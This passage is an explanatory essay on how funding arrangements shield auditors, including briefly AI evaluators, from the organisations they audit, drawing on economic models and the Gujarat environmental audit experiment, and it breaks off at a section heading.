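# How funding arrangements protect independent auditors from the organisations they audit

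## What it means to control an auditor's money

An auditing body is an organisation that examines another organisation's conduct, accounts or systems and reports its findings to outsiders. Accounting firms examine company accounts, inspectorates examine factories and ships, and supreme audit institutions, such as the US Government Accountability Office, examine national government spending. A newer group of evaluators examines artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An auditing body's income often depends on the audited party, the organisation it examines. Legislators, regulators and donors have tried to reduce this dependence with long contracts, compulsory charges on an industry, multi-year budgets and trusts. The question is how well these arrangements protect an auditing body, compared with fees and yearly budgets that the audited party can withhold.

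Outsiders want an auditor because the audited party knows more than they do and has reasons to make itself look good. The U.S. Supreme Court made this point in *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), when it refused to let an accounting firm withhold from the tax authority its working papers on a client's tax reserves. The justices reasoned that a lawyer is the client's advocate, while an auditor who certifies public accounts owes "ultimate allegiance" to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public. They added in a footnote that accounts must be accurate and the public must also perceive them as accurate. If investors came to see the auditor as the company's advocate, the audit might lose its value.

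An invented example shows how that loss comes about. An inspectorate examines 100 ferries, all belonging to one company, and 20 of them are unsafe. If the inspectors find and report every fault, they issue 80 safety certificates, all of them true. But if the company can punish the inspectorate, and fear of this leads the inspectors to pass half of the unsafe ferries, they issue 90 certificates, of which ten, or one in nine, are false. Passengers cannot tell which ten, so they have reason to trust all 90 less, and the company gets less credit for its safe ferries.

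Alexander Hamilton, in *The Federalist Papers No. 79* (1788), an essay defending the proposed US Constitution, wrote of judges that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". Some American states had already promised their judges permanent salaries, but Hamilton observed that legislatures had found ways round the promise. The Constitution therefore forbids cutting a judge's pay while the judge is in office. It allows increases because a salary that seemed generous in 1788 might be far too low fifty years later.

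### Four powers over the money

Under the clause that Hamilton defended, Congress supplies the judges' pay and may raise it but not reduce it. The phrase "who funds the auditor" does not distinguish between such powers. For an auditing body, it helps to separate four: supplying the money, setting the amount, stopping payment, and choosing who does the auditing.

An organisation can supply all of its auditor's money without controlling it. Suppose a ferry company carries 10 million passengers a year and must by law pay its inspectorate 40 cents for each, which provides the inspectorate's entire budget of $4 million. A tribunal sets the charge every five years after studying the inspectorate's costs. The tax office collects it, and the company loses its licence if it does not pay. A public appointments board picks the chief inspector. The company therefore cannot set the charge, stop the payments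 or choose the chief inspector.

Small changes to the design would give those powers back to the company. If the charge needed the company's consent each year, the company would have a say over the amount. If it could suspend payment while it disputed a report, it could stop the money. Less obviously, it could also stop an inspectorate's money if it could choose which inspectorate to use. Suppose the law kept the charge at 40 cents but allowed the company to pick among three licensed inspectorates. The company would still have to spend $4 million on inspection, but it could deny the money to any one inspectorate by choosing another. *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of audit regimes in nine industries by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, describes the incentives in the same way. An auditor appointed by a public authority has reason to do good work in order to win the next appointment,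 while an auditor selected by the audited party has reason to be lenient. The paper presents these as idealised types, and real auditors vary.

An audited organisation can also decide how much money its auditor gets without supplying that money. A transport ministry that ran the ferries itself, for example, could set the inspectorate's funding each year even though taxpayers provided it.

Regulators' own accounts suggest that the separation matters in practice. *Financial resources*, a chapter by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports on its 2021 survey of 57 regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport. Half were funded entirely by fees, 28% entirely by the national budget, and the rest by a mixture. The OECD concluded that how funding needs are determined, budgets set and funds released matters at least as much as the source of the money.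 Among 41 regulators that took fees from their industry, 43% set the fee level themselves and another 45% proposed it to a parliament, government or ministry.

Relying on audited organisations for money still carries some risk, even if they do not control it. If ferry traffic collapses, so does the inspectorate's income, and fee-funded regulators in the survey named a downturn in their sector as a main threat to their funding. A legal duty to pay also protects an auditor only as far as it is enforced. Some utilities do not pay the fees they owe the Albanian water regulator. Because the court procedure is slow, the regulator first meets their managers and tries to agree terms of payment. In such cases the audited party keeps some power to withhold money, despite its legal duty to pay.

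By the simple test in the Academy for Educational Development's (2013) review of regulators' finances, a funding scheme promotes independence if the money arrives whatever the regulator decides. The test has to cover future contracts as well as the current one because, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*, an auditor whose fee does not vary with the result may still expect future work to depend on a favourable result. Independence therefore depends heavily on what happens at renewal, when the payer may decide to continue, cut or end the funding.

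### The main arrangements

The most familiar arrangement for company accounts is auditee-pays, in which the audited party chooses its auditor and pays it directly. In the US, under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), a committee of the company's board appoints the auditor, sets its pay and decides whether to keep it. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and the company must provide the funds to pay the auditor. Managers lose formal control of the appointment, but the company as a whole still holds all four powers.

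An annual appropriation is money that a legislature must approve each year before a public body may spend it. The OECD calls the budget decision a "pinch-point", a moment with greater potential for undue influence, and found that 90% of the regulators it surveyed had yearly budgets. Half of the regulators surveyed were funded only by fees, so charging industry evidently does not remove the yearly decision.

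A levy is a charge on a whole industry, set by rule, that funds the body overseeing it. One such levy funds the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of US listed companies. The U.S. Congress's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* created the board. Section 109 of the Act requires companies to pay their share of an annual fee, even if they dislike the board's work, and keeps the board outside the process by which Congress appropriates public funds. The U.S. Code's chapter *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2002) makes the board's budget subject to the SEC's approval.

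Under a multi-year settlement, the payer fixes the budget for several years. Even if the payer stays the same, a five-year settlement replaces five yearly renewals with one. Not every multi-year budget is fully binding, however. Peru's finance ministry approves three-year budget programmes for the country's regulators, but only the first year is binding, and the ministry may revise the later figures as economic conditions and government priorities change. These programmes therefore protect regulators from punishment no better than an annual budget would.

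An irrevocable trust is a legal fund whose donor, which may well be the audited party, cannot take back what it has paid in. Trustees spend the money under the terms of a founding deed. The protection covers only money already in the trust. If the capital is small and the auditing body depends on top-ups, the donor can decline to pay each one, just as it could decline to renew a grant.

In a pooled fund, several payers contribute and the fund's managers choose and pay the auditors. A contributor that resents a report cannot dismiss the auditor who wrote it, though it can stop contributing if contributions are voluntary.

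Under philanthropic funding, a foundation or private donor pays the auditor. The audited party then has no control over the money, but the donor does, and a grant has an end date like any other contract. For evaluators of the most capable AI systems, the choice among all these arrangements remains open, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any single one.

The table shows who usually holds each power. In practice, arrangements can be combined. For example, a levy can run on a multi-year settlement, and a foundation can pay into a pooled fund.

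| Arrangement | Who supplies the money | Who sets the amount | Who can stop it | Who chooses the auditing body or its head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays | Audited party | Audited party, by bargaining with the auditor | Audited party, at renewal or by dismissal | Audited party |
| Annual appropriation | Taxpayers | Legislature, often on the government's proposal | Legislature, every year | Legislature or government, under statute |
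| Levy | All companies in the industry | The overseeing body, a ministry or a legislature, under a rule | Whoever can change the rule; no single company | Public authority, under statute |
| Multi-year settlement | Taxpayers or industry | Government, legislature or regulator, once per term | The same authority at the end of the term, or earlier if it reopens the settlement | As under the arrangement that it extends |
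| Irrevocable trust | Donor, who may be the audited party | Donor at the start; trustees afterwards | Trustees, within the deed; the donor can only refuse new money | Trustees, or a procedure in the deed |
| Pooled fund | Several payers | Fund managers, within what the payers contribute | Managers for one auditor; payers for the fund, if they contribute voluntarily | Fund managers |
| Philanthropy | Foundation or private donor | Donor | Donor, usually at the end of a grant | Donor chooses which body to support |

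### A company that pays and a legislature that votes

A company that pays its auditor can take its business to another firm, so an auditor who offends the company can lose its fees. The loss matters more when the client provides a larger share of the firm's income. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere typically treat a client as a possible threat to independence when it brings in 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A firm with hundreds of clients also has a reputation to protect, and it may lose more if a cover-up is exposed than if one client leaves.

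Unlike a company, a government usually cannot switch to a more lenient auditor, because a supreme audit institution usually has one funder and no rival. The government can instead weaken the institution by cutting its budget, without asking it to change an opinion. The institution then has fewer staff, completes fewer audits and reports later.

Parliaments also have a legitimate claim to control what their auditors spend, since they are supposed to control public money. Reformers have therefore mostly tried to move decisions about the auditor's budget from the executive, whose ministries the auditor examines, to the legislature. INTOSAI's *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence* (2007), a statement of principles by the international organisation of supreme audit institutions, says that the executive should not control or direct the auditor's access to resources. The legislature is responsible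 for ensuring that those resources are sufficient, and the auditor may appeal directly to the legislature if they are not. IDI's *What is SAI independence*, a guide from INTOSAI's development arm, adds that the auditor should be free to spend its budget as it sees fit during the year.

How much this achieves depends on how independent parliament is from the executive. Where the governing party has a secure majority in parliament, the people who vote on the auditor's budget may be close colleagues of the people it embarrasses. Hamilton's objection to the "occasional grants" of a legislature applies fully in that case.

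### Money beside the other conditions

The ferry inspectorate, even with its assured $4 million, would be of little use if the company could keep inspectors off its ships or block their reports, or if the transport minister could dismiss the chief inspector at will. Hamilton ranked fixed pay second to permanency in office. INTOSAI puts money last among its eight principles, after long and fixed terms for the institution's head, unrestricted access to information, and freedom to decide what a report contains and when to publish it. These provisions describe an ideal, and INTOSAI concedes that no supreme audit institution meets all of them.

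An audited organisation can influence its auditor by controlling access, much as it could by controlling money. AI developers submit to outside evaluation voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that would endanger their access to the next model. An evaluator with a large endowment would face the same pressure. Secure funding is therefore one of several conditions for independence, and a study that finds no benefit from it may have examined auditors who lacked another.

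### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic theorists can work out what behaviour an incentive encourages and under what conditions, for instance whether an auditor with more to lose from dismissal has more reason to keep quiet. They cannot establish how strongly real auditors respond, and their answers depend on their assumptions about reputation and the chance that someone will catch a false report.

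Controlled experiments come closest to isolating a cause. If researchers assign auditors to different payers at random, a later difference in their reports is unlikely to come from differences between the companies they examined. But a reform often changes several rules at once, and researchers can then measure only their combined effect. Results from one group of auditors in one setting also may not apply to a national audit office or an AI laboratory.

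Statistical comparisons draw on large numbers of ordinary audits with real money at stake, but nobody assigned the contracts at random. Companies with clean books may be more willing to sign long contracts, in which case long contracts will be associated with clean books even if contract length has no effect. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but whether other differences explain the results remains open to argument.

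In the OECD's survey, 41% of regulators on mixed funding said they had too little money over the previous five years, a considerably higher share than among those with a single source. The OECD cautions that the correlation may not be causal. It sent out the questionnaire in January 2021, when the pandemic had disrupted many budgets, and the answers reflect only what officials experienced and were willing to report.

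Case histories can establish the order of events, such as a critical report followed by an angry minister and then a smaller budget. One good case can prove that an arrangement can fail, or that it once held under pressure. But cases cannot show how often arrangements fail, because historians mostly learn of the quarrels that became public, and an auditor who softens a report beforehand avoids the quarrel. Comparing many cases does not by itself solve this problem. Stein and colleagues state that their study of nine industries does not directly measure how well the audit regimes work or quantitatively establish a causal link.

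## What economic theory predicts about guaranteed funding

A company cannot take back an audit fee it has paid, so its financial hold over an auditor comes from future audits. In *Auditor independence, 'low balling', and disclosure regulation*, Linda DeAngelo (1981) explains why an auditor can expect to profit from those audits even in a competitive market. In *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, Simunic and Stein (1986) trace her argument to the assumption that an auditor's costs for a given client fall over time as its staff come to know the company.

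Suppose a company needs five yearly audits. Any firm would spend $3 million on its first audit of this company and $2 million on each one after that, for a total of $11 million. Leaving interest aside, firms competing for the work will bid the fee down to $2.2 million a year. The winner loses $800,000 in the first year and recovers it by making $200,000 in each of the next four. A rival that took over in the third year would need about $2.33 million a year to break even, because it would have to spend an extra $1 million learning about the company. The company therefore has no financial reason to switch, but it may want to switch anyway after an unwelcome report.

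Accountants call the cheap first bid "low balling". The $200,000 is a quasi-rent, a surplus above cost that the auditor loses if the client leaves. If the company dismisses the auditor after two audits, the auditor forgoes the remaining $600,000 and never recovers its first-year loss. This gives the company bargaining power. The pressure comes from the surplus still to come, which depends on keeping the client, and not from the low bid itself, because by the third year the auditor has lost the $800,000 whatever it reports. If a regulator banned cheap first bids, incumbents would still have lower costs than newcomers and so would still have a surplus to protect.

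An auditor's other clients can give it a reason not to bend a report to keep one client. DeAngelo's *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981) treats the combined surplus from these other clients as a "collateral bond", because some of them may leave if a bent report is exposed. Suppose that all clients are equally valuable, that a bent report has a 5% chance of exposure, and that half of the other clients would leave after exposure. A firm with ten clients that bends a report to keep one of them would lose, on average, about a quarter of a client. A firm with 100 clients would lose about two and a half. Under these assumptions, a firm gains from bending the report only if it has fewer than 41 clients. DeAngelo concluded that larger audit firms should be more independent.

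This conclusion has weak points. Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown a significant learning curve in auditing, and they called the evidence on whether large firms do better audits inconclusive. If large firms do better audits and clients value them, those firms should be able to charge more. The eight biggest firms charged significantly more than others in a sample of 136 Australian companies, but no more in a sample of 397 US audits.

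The bond also works only if other clients want an honest auditor, and there is some evidence that they do. The University of Michigan's *Companies flee audit firms who lose big clients* reports research by Mihir Mehta and two colleagues on cases where an industry's leading company left one of the six biggest accounting firms to get a better audit. Other companies in the industry became 36% more likely to dismiss the same firm over the next two years. However, these were listed companies with investors to reassure. Clients that all have something to hide might prefer a firm that distorts its reports, in which case a reputation for honesty would lose a firm business.

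Finally, the example depends heavily on its clients being the same size. A firm with 100 clients may depend on one of them for a third of its income, and the partner in charge of a large account may depend on it for nearly all of hers. *Audit Quality* (Arruñada, 2000) therefore treats diversified fee income as the key part of an auditor's private incentives for quality.

Many auditing bodies have no such bond. A supreme audit institution has a single funder, so it has no other clients to lose. An evaluator that worked for only four AI companies would be little better off, because on the same assumptions it would risk losing the equivalent of less than a tenth of a client by distorting a report to keep one. Protection for these bodies has to come from limits on the payer's power to withdraw the money.

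### A model of renewal

A simple model can show how much protection a funding guarantee offers. It is an illustration, and its figures are invented. Suppose an auditing body earns a surplus of R each year and expects this to continue indefinitely. It values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The payer cannot stop the money for another n years. If the body publishes an adverse report, there is a probability q that the payer retaliates by ending the funding for good at the first opportunity. The body's expected loss from the report is then

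q × δ^n × R/(1 − δ).

The last part of the formula, R/(1 − δ), is the value of receiving R every year for ever, starting today. The middle part, δ^n, reduces that value because the loss begins n years from now. Multiplying by q allows for the chance that the payer does not retaliate.

If R is $2 million, δ is 0.9 and q is 0.5, the endless stream of surplus is worth $20 million. Under annual renewal, the payer has already committed this year's money and can first withhold next year's, so n is 1 and the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.9 × $20 million, or $9.0 million. With five years left on a contract, the expected loss is $5.9 million, but it rises to $9.0 million in the last year, when n is 1 again. A body with a single non-renewable term has no later funding to lose, so its expected loss is zero.

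The R of a public or charitable body is less obvious than an accounting firm's, because such a body makes no profit. Its staff still lose something if it shrinks or closes, such as salaries above what they could earn elsewhere and the chance to do work they believe in. Even a dedicated evaluator may therefore soften a report. If she thinks her future audits will save lives, she has a strong reason to protect them, and she may persuade herself that this justifies softening one report.

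In this model, a guarantee delays the threat, so its protection weakens as renewal approaches. Averaged over a five-year contract, the expected loss is $7.4 million, only 18% less than under annual renewal. If length were the only protection, a contract would need 22 years left to bring the expected loss below $1 million. Extra years reduce the loss by a larger share for people who give less weight to the future. Having five years left instead of one reduces the expected loss by 76% if δ is 0.7 and by 34% if δ is 0.9.

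The model also implies that auditors will be tempted to time their reports. An auditor that finishes a critical report in the last year of its contract can reduce its expected loss from $9.0 million to about $5.9 million by delaying publication until the payer has signed for another five years, which means readers get the findings late. A rolling contract would remove this temptation. Each year the payer decides whether to add another year to the end of the contract, so a refusal always takes effect five years later. Because of this delay, the expected loss stays at about $5.9 million even though the payer makes a decision every year.

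So far q has been constant, which assumes the payer stays equally angry however long it has to wait. But ministers and chief executives leave office, and new ones may not care about a report that embarrassed their predecessors. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 50% if the payer can act next year, and falls by a fifth with each further year of delay. The table compares the two cases.

| Years until the payer can stop the money | Expected loss if the chance of retaliation stays at 50% | Expected loss if the chance falls by a fifth with each further year |
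|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5.9 million | $2.4 million |
| 4 | $6.6 million | $3.4 million |
| 3 | $7.3 million | $4.7 million |
| 2 | $8.1 million | $6.5 million |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $9.0 million |
| Average over the contract | $7.4 million | $5.2 million |

The five-year contract reduces the average expected loss by 42% if the payer's anger fades and by 18% if it does not, but the last year is as dangerous as before. Delay could even harm the auditing body if the payer's grievances add up. A government that would forgive one hostile report might not forgive five when the contract comes up for renewal, and q would then rise over the contract.

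The figures also cover only the surplus that the body loses when the funding stops. An accounting firm that loses a client can usually move the staff to other work, but a specialised body with one funder may have to close, pay off its staff and break its lease. Suppose a sudden closure would cost another $10 million, while a body with several years to prepare could limit this to $2 million. The expected loss is then $13.5 million under annual renewal and $6.5 million with five years left. These closure costs make the guarantee worth much more, because it gives the body time to find other funders. But if the payer can wait until the final months to decide, the expected loss returns to $13.5 million in the last year. A clause requiring the payer to decide two years before the money runs out would keep the expected loss at or below $8.9 million.

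Competition among auditors lowers R, the surplus an auditor earns from each client, but raises q, the chance of dismissal, because a disappointed client can easily find a replacement. If competition halves the surplus to $1 million and raises the chance of dismissal from 50% to 90%, the expected loss under annual renewal falls from $9.0 million to $8.1 million. If the surplus falls only to $1.5 million, the expected loss rises to $12.2 million. Rules that encourage companies to put their audits out to tender could therefore make auditors either more or less independent.

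A single non-renewable term looks best in this model. Italian companies appoint their auditors for fixed terms of several years, which offers a way to test whether auditors behave differently when they have no renewal ahead. But by DeAngelo's reasoning, an auditor is careful partly because it would lose future income if someone exposed a bad report. An auditor with no future income from anyone therefore has no financial reason to protect its reputation, just as it has no reason to please the payer.

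### Bribes and future jobs

The renewal model includes only one way to influence an auditor, the loss of its funding. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) examines what happens when the supervised party can also offer the supervisor something. Its model has three levels: a principal who wants information, a supervisor who collects it, and an agent whose work the supervisor checks. In one example, a factory owner cannot judge the quality of the pieces a worker makes, so the owner relies on a report from a production engineer, who takes a sample and counts the faulty ones. Other examples of the three levels include shareholders, managers and workers, or a bank, an auditor and the audited firm.

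The theoretical case for guaranteed funding is clearest when the owner can observe every payment between the engineer and the worker. The owner then pays the engineer the same amount regardless of the report. This leaves the engineer with no incentive to lie, so the owner can use the report to set the worker's pay.

The solution fails once the worker can secretly reward the engineer. The worker earns more if the engineer reports fewer faults, and the two can share the gain. In Tirole's example, an owner who could have learned everything by paying an ordinary salary now learns nothing however much he pays, and would do better not to hire an engineer. Tirole notes that this complete failure is specific to the example. If the owner later sees a result that reflects the true quality of the work, he can make the engineer's pay depend on that result.

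A constant income removes the reason to lie but provides no reason to refuse a bribe. The ferry inspectorate receives its assured $4 million whether its inspectors pass an unsafe ferry or fail it. The inspectors therefore have no financial reason to prefer either result, and even a small favour from the ferry company could persuade them to pass it. Only their honesty or the fear of some other penalty would stop them.

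Tirole expected most such favours to be something other than money. A job offer is an obvious example. An inspector who hopes to join the ferry company in two years has a reason to be lenient now, even if parliament has funded her inspectorate for the next fifty. Tirole offered modest evidence for hidden favours and described some of it as casual. He drew on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly took their workers' side. Controllers sometimes falsified information so that the group they monitored could reach acceptable results.

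Long relationships make such arrangements easier to sustain, because each side can return the other's favours. Tirole suggested that this is one reason organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. This complicates the case for multi-year funding, because if a ten-year contract gives the inspectorate secure money but also keeps the same inspectors on the same ships, they may stop fearing the company and become friends with it instead. A legislature can avoid this by guaranteeing the inspectorate's budget for a long time while rotating the inspectors.

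Heavier fines for the audited party can make collusion harder to prevent, as Kofman and Lawarree (1993) showed in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. In their model, shareholders use an auditor's reports to deal with a manager who knows more than they do. A manager who faces a harsher punishment may offer the auditor a larger bribe, which makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest. The model includes internal auditors, who may collude with the manager, and external auditors, who cost more but are assumed never to collude. Kofman and Lawarree found that it can be best to send in the external auditor at random.

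Suppose a hypothetical ferry company faces a $200,000 fine for a dangerous fault, and an honest outsider re-examines one ferry in ten, chosen at random. Hiding the fault would avoid the fine nine times in ten, so the company would pay an inspector up to $180,000 to do it. The inspector would be caught only one time in ten, so the penalty for a false report must be at least $1.8 million to deter her. Few inspectors could pay that. If the outsider re-examines half of the ferries, the company would offer at most $100,000, and a $200,000 penalty is enough. In both cases, a fine ten times larger would require a penalty ten times larger. The loss of a secure, well-paid post can form part of this penalty, if the inspector can be dismissed for a false report.

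### Whether secure auditors still work hard

The main objection to guaranteed funding is that people who cannot lose their money may stop doing the work that justifies it. Tirole's result about constant pay does not rule this out, because he assumed the supervisor's effort was fixed. An engineer on a constant income has no reason to lie about the faulty pieces, but he also has no financial reason to look for them carefully.

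DeAngelo defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a problem and report it. Suppose that an auditor under threat discovers 80% of problems and reports 60% of those, so that outsiders learn of 48%. With guaranteed funding, it reports 90% of what it finds. If its discovery rate falls to 60%, outsiders learn of 54% and are better off. If the rate falls to 50%, they learn of only 45% and are worse off. In this example, guaranteed funding helps outsiders only if the auditor still discovers more than about 53% of problems.

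An audited party may also pay for this kind of neglect. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cases in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring. This is harder to detect than a false report because the supervisor has no findings to hide. They also found that the principal can ignore this danger when supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

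A related objection is that guaranteed funding makes bad auditors harder to hold accountable. Auditing bodies can waste money, pursue grudges or go on using methods that stopped working years ago. A parliament that has promised them ten years of funding has given up the option of cutting their budget in response, and the taxpayers or companies who supply the money have to keep paying.

How much a funding guarantee weakens an auditor's incentive to work hard depends on who could otherwise withdraw the money. Shareholders or a legislature may want the auditor to find problems, and their power to withdraw funding can then encourage hard work. An audited company that fears the findings has little reason to reward a thorough search. It may dismiss an auditor for being slow or expensive, but it is unlikely to dismiss one for missing a fault it wanted to keep quiet. A guarantee that stops such a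 company from withdrawing funding therefore removes little of the pressure on the auditor to work hard.

Even where the threat does encourage effort, checks on accuracy can take its place. A backcheck, in which someone else repeats the measurement, exposes both the inspector who never looked and the one who took a bribe, since both certified an unsafe ferry. The payer can then reward accurate findings, whether or not they are welcome. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) tried this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Their experiment, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, combined random backchecks with payment from a central pool. Auditors there later received a bonus for accurate reports, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of impact evaluations.

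The 1993 model relies on an incorruptible outsider, who may not exist. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, dropped that assumption and had two corruptible supervisors control each other. For example, suppose two inspectors know of the same fault and the company offers each $50,000 to stay silent. The regulator offers $80,000 to an inspector who reports the fault while the other hides it, and penalises the one who hid it. Each inspector then earns more by reporting if she expects the other to stay silent, and avoids the penalty by reporting if she expects the other to report. The arrangement is likely to be weaker if the same two inspectors work together for years, because they may come to trust each other to stay silent.

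Rewarding auditors for honesty also costs money. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1996) considers a principal who cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones and so must pay both to refuse bribes. If 10 of 100 auditors would take bribes without a $20,000 bonus, the principal must pay the bonus to all 100. That costs $2 million, or $200,000 for each auditor whose conduct changes. The principal may therefore prefer to tolerate some collusion, although this makes auditing a weaker deterrent.

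Backchecks are most useful where a second person can measure the same thing. For example, an outsider can recount a ferry's lifeboats the next morning. It is harder to check an auditor's judgement that a company has set aside enough money for a disputed tax bill, because competent accountants may disagree in good faith. If the payer penalised every such disagreement, auditors would learn to give the answer they expected the checker to give.

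## Controlled experiments on who pays the assessor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an independent environmental audit every year. For most of that time each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. Duflo and colleagues spent two years testing whether auditors reported more honestly when factories could no longer choose them or pay them directly.

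Under the ordinary system, an audit firm visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator. To guard against conflicts of interest, the rules bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, limit each audit team to 15 plants a year, and allow the regulator to strike off auditors who file false reports.

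These safeguards had little effect. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), and plants that disclosed what they paid reported an average of 24,000. Properly sampling a textile plant and analysing the results would have cost about 40,000, so evidently many auditors were selling reports without taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Factory owners went to court to have the requirement abolished, arguing that the regulator was not following up the audits, and lost.

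### The reformed audits

The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, to a reformed scheme for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Each plant in the reformed scheme had an auditor chosen by lottery, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.

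In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the ordinary plants, where auditors had no reason to expect it. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems. The shares in the table are approximate, and those for all pollutants were calculated from the effects Duflo and colleagues estimated.

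| Share of readings | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants: within the legal limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Chimney particulates: just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney particulates: just under the limit, according to backchecks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. Auditors in the reformed scheme still reported far more particulate readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the colleges found. An invented number in this range is convenient because it passes without looking suspiciously clean.

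Some firms (9 of 42 in 2009 and 15 of 34 in 2010) worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms with itself and found that its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the reformed plants. This is the most persuasive result in the study, because it shows that the results differed not only because more honest firms volunteered for the reformed scheme, but also because the same firms reported differently when someone else chose, paid and checked them.

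About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the plants that did file might have differed between the groups. Adjusting for the plants' known characteristics left the effect on false reports of compliance largely unchanged.

### What the factories did

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and they found no clear change in air pollution.

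The size of this effect is much less certain than the improvement in reporting. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for much of the estimate. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and the extreme readings were probably genuine.

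The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the ones furthest above it. A truthful audit gives a plant little reason to change if nobody acts on the result, and the regulator was much more likely to act against the worst polluters. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% for pollution up to one and a half times the limit.

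*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also describes a separate inspection arm of the experiment. The project hired recently retired staff of the regulator to visit a random half of a larger group of plants more often, which raised inspections from about two to four a year. The regulator cited these plants for more violations, but in a preliminary analysis their pollution was only about 0.1 standard deviations lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers attributed this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

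The estimated effects of honest audits and extra inspections on pollution differ by about 0.1 standard deviations. This is small compared with the uncertainty in the audit estimate alone, so the results do not justify concluding that honest audits reduce pollution but extra inspections do not. The inspection arm does show that more scrutiny does not reliably make factories cleaner.

### Which change made the auditors honest

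The experiment changed assignment, payment and backchecks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that each would work alone, since plants that still chose their auditors could have picked lenient ones, and unchecked auditors could have taken bribes.

Auditors in the reformed scheme reported higher pollution from the start of the first year, before any bonus existed, so the bonus cannot explain the whole effect. When the bonus began in 2010, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, after falling through the previous year. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but every auditor in the scheme became eligible at once, so there was no random comparison group. The researchers had also just shown each auditor the accuracy scores for its first-year readings,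 which may also have affected reporting.

Backchecks may also have helped on their own. At ordinary plants, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a backcheck, though Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee alone is a less likely explanation. The pool paid about 21,000 rupees more than the ordinary price, but an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 more to take them properly. On these averages, switching to real measurements would have reduced the auditor's profit. The higher fee made honest work more affordable, but the researchers thought it would have changed little without backchecks.

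The main gap in the experiment's evidence on secure funding is that the researchers raised the pool from research funds, and the plants in the reformed scheme did not pay their auditors. The experiment therefore did not test whether factories would keep paying into a pool whose auditors exposed them. Owners who had already sued to end the audits might well have resisted. The experiment also did not test a pool run by a regulator under pressure from industry, because the researchers conducted the lottery.

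The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors they checked. They roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the benefit figure depends mostly on uncertain assumptions about the harm pollution does. Their 2013 report recommended that the regulator assign auditors at random each year, hire outsiders to do backchecks and fix the structure of payments.

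### Changing only who hires the auditor

In a laboratory market, researchers can change who hires the auditor without changing other conditions. Volunteers play managers, investors and auditors, and earn money from their decisions. The researchers know the true value of whatever the auditor examines, so they can count every false report, which is rarely possible with real company accounts.

In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) varied who could hire and fire the auditor. Their results suggest that auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, held this power. This supports the idea that control over hiring matters even without backchecks or a central pool. It is less clear how far the result applies to real audits, because shareholders in a large company are scattered, know little about the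 available auditors and may in practice leave the choice to managers. Investors who hope to sell their shares soon may also prefer a flattering report.

An auditor's loyalties may change along with its incentives when investors take over the hiring. Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018), in *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, distinguish economic accountability to whoever does the hiring from psychological accountability to the people the auditor works for. A funding guarantee such as a long contract reduces the auditor's fear of losing money, but it does not change whom the auditor feels it is working for.

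### Experts who believed they had a side

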